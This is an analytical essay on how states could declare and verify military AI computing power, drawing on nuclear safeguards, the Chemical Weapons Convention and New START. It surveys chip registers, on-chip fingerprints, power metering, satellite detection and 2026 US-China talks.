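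A less reassuring state might later use paragraph 14. If it had its own enrichment plants, it could announce a submarine programme, legally withdraw uranium from safeguards and then build a bomb with it. Brazil, which enriches uranium, is already developing a nuclear submarine. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued on 18 November that the IAEA's board and all its member states should settle the South Korean arrangement. The US State Department replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate one (Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026)). China has a strategic interest in stopping both fleets, but the arrangements will set precedents regardless of its motives.

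Even so, paragraph 14 demands more of a government than the EU AI Act, which requires no notice when an army uses an AI system exclusively for defence. Under paragraph 14, an army that takes uranium out of safeguards has to notify an international body and declare how much it holds.

### States that choose what inspectors see

The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. In the 1960s, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that safeguards would burden their nuclear companies while American and British competitors escaped them. In December 1967 the United States and Britain therefore offered to open their civilian plants to inspection, but not plants with direct national-security significance. All five powers now have voluntary-offer agreements, under which each state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA chooses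 which of them to inspect.

A nuclear power may also withdraw material from safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's finding for 2024 that material in the five states' inspected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements permit. The offers made competition between companies fairer, but they were never meant to show what the five governments hold for weapons.

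India never joined the NPT and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In March 2006 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian and military facilities in exchange for access to foreign fuel and technology. It promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. According to Outlook India's *India's Separation Plan*, these were four reactors already under safeguards, two under construction and eight others. The Congressional Research Service (2006) estimated that the 14 would supply about 65% of the country's nuclear energy. It also reported experts' warnings that the type of facility mattered as well as the number.

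India decided for itself which facilities were civilian. The plan from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) said the weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power, which made the two hard to separate, and called the division "solely an Indian determination". The government told the Parliament of India (2006) that it alone would classify future reactors, and that the plan placed no limits on its fast breeder programme. This was an important omission because breeder reactors can make more plutonium than they consume. The Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* found that the plan had created a third category, civilian but without safeguards, and that its overlap with the other two was not transparent.

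Critics' main objection was that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. India had little uranium, and its mines had to supply both power stations and bombs. One of its standard 220-megawatt reactors uses roughly 35 tonnes of natural uranium a year. If the reactor burned imported fuel instead, India could irradiate those 35 tonnes in another reactor and extract about 30 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, nearly four significant quantities. The inspectors' accounts at the power station would still balance. K. Subrahmanyam, a prominent Indian strategist, had advised India in December 2005 to classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian and save its own uranium for weapons.

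It is hard to tell how much India used this opportunity. By most public estimates, its arsenal roughly tripled between 2006 and 2025, but so did Pakistan's, without such a deal. Weapons production also depends on suitable reactors and reprocessing plants, so spare uranium does not necessarily become plutonium.

The same substitution could happen with chips. If a country's civilian companies import American chips under licence and open their data centres to inspectors, its army can take more of the chips made at home. Inspectors at the civilian sites would find no violation.

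### Two attempts to reach military stocks

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to bring plutonium from dismantled weapons under inspection. Ordinary safeguards did not suit the task, because measuring a weapon part's exact mass, shape and composition would reveal how to build one. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the initiative, describes an approach in which the state first processes the material until it holds no secrets. Inspectors can then examine it, provided the state promises not to use it in weapons again. But the processing takes years, and the material stays unchecked until then.

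Engineers developed an "information barrier". An instrument measures a sealed container, and a computer compares the result with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees only whether the item passes. Both sides need a way to check that the equipment neither leaks secrets nor gives false answers.

*The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over the six years and reports substantial progress on the technology, but the two governments let the project end in 2002 without placing any plutonium under the new system. Shea still recommends the work as a starting point for verifying disarmament (*The Trilateral Initiative: A Model For The Future?*). The technical work had to start long before anyone knew whether governments would want it, because negotiators would have had nothing to put in a treaty without it.

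Governments have made even less progress on a treaty to end production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993, and two years later the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate for talks. The mandate left open whether the treaty would cover material that states already had. Pakistan, which has long argued that it holds less than India, wants existing stocks included and objects to the special treatment India got in its deal with Washington. The Conference works by consensus, which has let Pakistan block negotiations since 2009. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer make such material for weapons, but no international inspector checks this.

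### Are chips like uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and it argues that the amount of compute determines a model's abilities much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. Sastry and colleagues drew a similar analogy but noted a flaw in it. Chips process data much as centrifuges enrich uranium, so they correspond more closely to the centrifuges than to the uranium.

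| Property | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No, one chip does many jobs in turn |
| How accurately can inspectors count it? | With measurement errors | Exactly, by serial number |
| How fast can a state change its use? | Days to a year | Minutes |
| Does it carry a sign of its purpose? | Enrichment level, though submarines can use weapon-grade fuel | No |
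| How long does it stay useful? | Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms | Several years |
| Can border guards detect it? | Often, because it is radioactive | Not by radiation |
| How many suppliers are there? | Few | Few |

Chips would be easier to count than plutonium because inspectors would not have to allow for measurement error. But they would learn little from a complete count about how the chips had been used. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can discover misuse because uranium is missing or is more enriched than the operator declared. In a data centre, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. Every chip could be in its rack on inspection day even if the data centre had spent the previous month on work for a military model.

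The speed at which chips can switch from civilian to military work makes the problem worse. The IAEA can visit a store of plutonium metal every few weeks because making bomb parts from it takes a week or more. Ten eight-chip servers could fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens in about four hours, which no schedule of visits could catch. A monthly visit might coincide with a large training run, which can last for weeks, but the inspector would still have to find out what the chips were calculating.

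A significant quantity for chips would also be difficult to choose. Suppose inspectors adopted the number of H100s that can perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 35% of peak speed, which is about 3,700. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, 230 of the same chips would be enough to train an equally capable model three years later. The IAEA has kept its figure for plutonium at 8 kilograms for more than four decades because the physics of plutonium does not change, but inspectors of compute would need a smaller figure and a bigger budget every year.

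Existing stocks of chips matter for less time than existing stocks of plutonium because chips become obsolete quickly. A treaty that stops plutonium production but ignores existing stocks leaves today's nuclear powers ahead for thousands of years, which is why Pakistan objects to one. Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived about two years after the H100 and are some two and a half times as fast, so a secret stock of H100s would lose most of its importance within a decade. Inspectors who tracked only new chips would therefore know most of what mattered after a few years, but they would have to keep tracking new chips indefinitely.

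Inspectors can't rely on a site's size to reveal it, whether the site enriches uranium or houses chips. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments exposed it only in 2009. A frontier training run would be harder to hide than Fordow was, but adapting an existing model takes only one server.

Trained models have no close nuclear equivalent. A state can use a kilogram of plutonium in only one bomb, but it can copy a model's weights without limit and send them abroad electronically. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that releasing weights could undermine controls built around hardware. Inspecting chips can show where new models might come from but can't recall existing ones.

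### What can governments copy?

Some features of safeguards would work well for computing power. The model agreement counts a loss of material "for purposes unknown" as diversion, so inspectors don't have to prove that a state was building a bomb. An inspectorate for compute could likewise treat 5,000 missing chips as a violation without finding the model trained on them. Safeguards also cover peaceful nuclear work under a state's control "anywhere", including outside its territory. Such a clause would matter even more for chips than for uranium, because a ministry can rent a cluster in another country.

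Governments could also apply a version of Paragraph 14 to military chips. A defence ministry would declare how many chips it was taking out of inspection, their type and when they were due back, without describing their work. Other governments would then know the size of the excluded stock, which they don't know now. This would reveal more about a ministry that trains large models than about one that adapts existing ones, because adaptation takes few chips.

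Supplier controls can also be applied to computing power. Countries that export nuclear technology have long made safeguards a condition of sale, and India accepted inspections at more reactors to get foreign fuel. The United States already attaches reporting conditions to chip exports to the Gulf. But exporters who want the sale, or the alliance, may let the buyer decide which of its sites are civilian, as they did with India. A buyer of chips could then offer inspectors a dozen university clusters while keeping its largest cluster closed.

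The separation of civilian from military material is the part of nuclear safeguards that transfers worst to computing power. Safeguards can leave military material out because civilian material is physically distinct or at least slow to convert, but civilian chips are neither. A government could order an inspected civilian cluster into military service within a day, so an agreement that covered only civilian chips would give a rival much less assurance than the NPT does.

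Baker was more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). According to the 2025 review, he argues that verification problems for AI could become about as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Early development is the more important condition, and the experience of the Trilateral Initiative supports it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* goes further and calls for technology that monitors computations in real time and ideally prevents violations, because occasional visits are not enough.

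The NPT's bargain would be harder to repeat than its methods. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections that the five nuclear powers did not have to accept, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are both among those five powers, and nothing obliges them to open a military data centre to inspectors. If governments copied the treaty unchanged, inspectors could visit the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany but could see El Capitan only if the United States invited them.

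## How could states declare military computing power to one another and check the declarations?

Nuclear safeguards leave out most military material, but the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START covered weapons held by armed forces. Governments declared these weapons to each other and let foreign inspectors check the declarations. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have worked out how states could do something similar with AI chips.

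### Two treaties that counted weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each new member 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and where it keeps them. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia held about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Members also declared 97 production plants. International inspectors watched the destruction of the declared stocks, and the United States finished last, in July 2023.

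Those figures cover only what states declared. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, and the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017, when Syria should have had none. For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, though none is known to have done so. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

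New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identification number and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host country opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

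The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to let inspections resume in August 2022, and President Putin suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its counting methods had worked, but the treaty still broke down over the war in Ukraine.

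Both treaties also covered things that are easier to count than computing power. A drum of nerve agent is a weapon whatever its owner intends, and a missile silo is visible in satellite photographs.

### What inspectors would have to notice

Suppose a government has promised to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP and wants to hide one. An H100 working at 35% of its peak speed performs:

10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year

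The hidden run would therefore need about 9,000 H100s for a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and xAI's Colossus uses slightly more per chip. At those rates, the hidden cluster would draw 12 to 14 megawatts.

The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026, so the government would have to hide 0.06% of them, or about 9,000, to do one hidden run a year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, the lowest figure would be enough for one hidden run a year and the middle figure for 15. Most of the chips probably went to companies, but nobody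 outside China knows where they all are.

If a state cheated by training a model slowly in secret, the model would be well behind the leading commercial models by the time it was finished, because the largest commercial runs probably exceed 10^27 FLOP already.

The hidden cluster would need fewer chips as algorithms improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes a threefold improvement each year, and at that rate 1,000 of the same chips would be enough after two years.

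### Agreeing what counts

The lowest threshold comes from that 2025 draft agreement, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. So that the ban could be checked, states would have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under MIRI's optimistic assumptions, a cluster of exactly 16 would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

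*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors could oversee frontier development without intruding on smaller activities.

Armed forces would first object to a low threshold for declaring data centres. MIRI's draft acknowledges that military and intelligence data centres may exceed 16 H100 equivalents for purposes unrelated to AI. A list of them would reveal much to a rival about where an army does its signal processing and planning.

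A high threshold for each site is easier for states to accept but also easier to evade, because a state could split its chips into clusters just below it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume as a precaution that developers will learn to train one model across many small data centres with little loss. Ten clusters of 900 chips could then train a model almost as well as one cluster of 9,000. A rule based on the total number of chips a ministry owns would close that gap, and declaring a single total would reveal less than listing the sites.

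No workable threshold covers the adaptation of existing models. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in 2025 would have fallen outside even MIRI's rule, which applies only above that number.

### Making the first declaration

MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days to submit a register of its clusters. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

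Generals would object to a register of data centre locations because an adversary could use it as a target list. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same objection over missiles, and under START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, they exchanged the coordinates of their sites in a classified agreement. They gave up less than states would by declaring data centres, because each side's satellites could already see most of the other's silos.

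A state can use cryptography to declare a site without revealing it immediately. A "commitment" is a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can learn the document's contents from the string, but if the owner later changes a single entry, the string no longer matches. Harack and colleagues propose commitments for models, data and code. The same method would suit a register of chips. A defence ministry could publish its total number of chips, hand over one commitment for each site, and reveal only the entries that inspectors picked at random.

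Commitments stop a ministry from changing its list after inspectors start asking questions. But they don't reveal sites the ministry never listed, so someone has to check the declared total against other evidence.

### Comparing it with the makers' records

The best independent evidence is the number of chips the world's factories have made. For each type of chip, inspectors would calculate:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips destroyed under supervision

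Few products are easier to audit at the factory than advanced chips. According to MIRI's draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factories, much as American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's missile plants under a 1987 treaty. They would also have to count China's growing domestic production. China is unlikely to accept Nvidia's records as proof of how many chips the US military has.

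Chips already sold are a bigger problem. A 1% error in the records for 15 million H100 equivalents would amount to 150,000, enough for sixteen hidden runs. To notice 9,000 missing chips, the records would have to be accurate to within 0.06%, and no one kept them for that purpose.

A regime could ignore old chips and wait for them to become obsolete. MIRI's draft rejects this on the grounds that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is dangerous, whatever their share of the total. That reasoning holds if the aim is to stop anyone from ever training a model of a certain capability, since 9,000 old H100s will still perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. The unmonitored share matters more if two governments only want to know that neither is far ahead.

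An intelligence agency that buys chips through other companies to hide its capacity would object to any register of buyers, but inspectors could check a declared chip count without one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses several ways to check where exported chips have gone, including random return requests, which require the holder to hand back selected chips at short notice. A ministry that had sent those chips to a secret site would struggle to return them in time.

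The same paper describes a less intrusive check. A chip responds to a signal from a trusted server, and the length of the delay shows the maximum distance between them. This works for a commercial data centre but not for a military one, because a chip on a closed network cannot respond to a foreign server.

### Letting inspectors in

Soviet leaders' objections to on-site inspection held up arms-control agreements for much of the Cold War. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. For computing power, the paper recommends starting with the largest data centres and letting inspectors examine only a few randomly chosen racks, mainly to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

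The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for "managed access", in which a host shows inspectors a declared fact and hides the rest. A host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and let inspectors see only a random selection of buildings. Most of these measures would transfer well to inspections of computing power. The exception is switching off computers, which does little harm to a chemical inspection but would hinder inspectors who came to check the computers themselves.

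Inspectors need much less access to count chips than to check how they are used. They could read the serial numbers of a random sample through an opening in a covered rack, as New START's inspectors counted covered warheads. For owners who want no visitors, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests removing the chosen chips and taking them to a neutral inspection site.

Governments can also make inspection easier before they agree to it. Harack and colleagues advise them not to put AI computers beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. For armed forces that must keep the locations of their computers secret, they propose research on data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would check the containers and fit them with monitors before the armed forces moved them somewhere undisclosed.

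MIRI's draft makes an exception to its rules for sensitive sites, which could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The draft acknowledges that other members may consider this unfair. The exception also gives a government that wants to cheat an obvious place to do so.

### Checking what the chips compute

Most later work builds on Shavit's proposal. Built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory, at random moments so the owner couldn't prepare for them. The owner would keep a record of every large training run. When inspectors examined a chip, the owner would have to show which recorded run had produced its fingerprints, and inspectors would test whether that record was genuine.

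Inspectors need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit gives the example of a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP completed in 30 days, in a world with ten million H100s working at full speed. The run would occupy about 49,000 chips, or one in 200. Inspectors would need to check about 500 chips a month to have a 90% chance of picking at least one that held an incriminating fingerprint.

Smaller training runs take more work to detect. For runs of 10^25 FLOP on chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to take 232,000 chip samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. This is a small burden for an arms-control regime, but the method works only on chips that inspectors know about and that run the right software.

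Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and accepted that some chips would have to stay exempt until someone found one. El Capitan would be an obvious candidate for exemption because of its nuclear weapons work, but it is fast enough for a training run large enough to require notification.

Power meters may help check these declarations. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power use could reveal what a determined state was computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports better results for one important case, in which an operator hides training inside a workload declared as ordinary use. A meter outside the chips detected the regular rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection in about one run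 in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. An operator hiding a 10^26-operation run would need more than 17,000 H100s for a year instead of 9,000.

An army should find a meter easier to accept than a fingerprint of its model, because the meter reads no data. It might still object that the readings would show when its analysts were busiest, such as just before an attack. Inspectors could address this by receiving only an alarm or by reading the records months later.

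States could also limit the connections between chips without exposing secrets. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than using it to answer questions does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside, which can carry text but is too slow for groups to train a large model together. An intelligence agency could run any secret model on such a machine, and inspectors would only need to check the cables. The limit would be less effective against some newer training, which consists largely of models generating attempts at tasks, because groups with slow outside links can do that well.

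None of these methods is enough if inspectors must know what a model was trained on or how it scores in a test. For such checks, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. The model's owner would send encrypted data, the other side would send its secret tests, and both would learn only the result. In a later article in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make rules credible without exposing states' secrets.

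The idea is sound for commercial models, but an agency that trains on intercepted messages would probably refuse to use it, however good the encryption. One mistake could show a rival what the agency can intercept. Armed forces are therefore more likely to agree to prove that a machine did no large training runs than to let others examine a training run they have declared.

### Looking for sites nobody declared

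MIRI's researchers think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The hidden run's 9,000 chips are close to the size at which detection becomes doubtful.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reaches a similar limit by a different method. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and all the data centres that a satellite-image classifier missed were smaller than 10 megawatts. Newer chips would make cheating easier, because about 3,600 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could do as much work in a year as 9,000 H100s while drawing perhaps 7 or 8 megawatts. On a large military base with its own power supply, the building that housed them would look like any other.

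Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The other three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance alone, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. The human layers could start first, because the technical ones can be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of problems.

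MIRI's draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Armies would probably refuse to accept this in a treaty, since it invites cleared staff to defect with secrets. They might accept a narrower version that let staff report undeclared chips or training runs to an agreed office, but not what the models were for. Baker and colleagues note that the method would still depend on how many people know and how loyal they are. A 9,000-chip site might employ only a few dozen people.

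Inspectors need to be able to visit the sites that intelligence points to. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much stronger rule, under which an inspection proceeds unless a large majority votes to stop it, though in a council of two only a unanimous vote would be a majority. The draft partly compensates for the veto by giving both governments all the inspectorate's information and leaving them free to spy on each other.

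### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Scope | Threshold | Military sites | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Large training runs | Left to governments | Chips can travel to a neutral site | Refusing a check suggests guilt |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations, large training runs, model tests | Left to governments | Assume states run the main projects | Not covered |
| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale training and use | Thousands of chips for months | Rules could include military limits | Several parties should approve any action |
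| Harack and colleagues | Five kinds of agreement | Small data centres too | Assume secrecy, propose neutral and movable sites | Left to governments |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | A halt to development of superintelligence | Over 16 H100 equivalents, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Fewer visits, more automatic checks | Sanctions, then disruption |

These proposals differ most in how much a government must give up before verification can begin. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI that far surpasses people, so they accept restrictions on research and, as a last resort, action to disrupt another state's project. They admit that the political will does not exist and outline a staged version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building. That first stage could stand alone, so a government that rejected a halt could still exchange registers of chips.

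Harack and colleagues are the most useful source on military AI because they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then. A register of clusters would not include a drone's computer, and armed forces would not want a rival's inspectors to examine it.

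More recent work has moved from general designs to particular instruments and diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation between the two countries to assess where verification could work.

### Where companies and governments stand

Much of the pressure for such tools now comes from inside the AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff at Anthropic, Google and Meta also signed.

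In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. In a November sequel, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

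In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also think it may be best to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. They argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures now.

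Amodei's law would govern companies, and the staff letter does not mention armed forces. A domestic slowdown could work without covering the military. An international one would not satisfy Beijing if it left out the Pentagon's computers, or Washington if it left out the PLA's, because either government could move a paused project onto a military cluster. Any international agreement to slow companies down would therefore have to include at least a count of military chips.

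Official diplomacy has not reached that point. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The dialogue is officially about "super intelligence", the term Trump and Xi agreed to use for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

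Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the planned incident channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, EconoTimes, 2026). Later that month in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side had explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an inspector cannot see whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or merely approved it.

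Wider forums have produced principles on military AI. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the document from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of these texts includes a provision for states to declare their chips.

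As a modest measure, the United States and China could use their planned channel to notify each other before a state body opens a computing cluster above an agreed size, without saying what the cluster is for. Washington and Moscow have warned each other before launching long-range missiles since 1988, and Russia said it would continue to do so even after it suspended New START. Nobody could fully check a notice about a cluster, but it would be a specific claim, and evidence from satellites, suppliers or a defector might later show it to be false.
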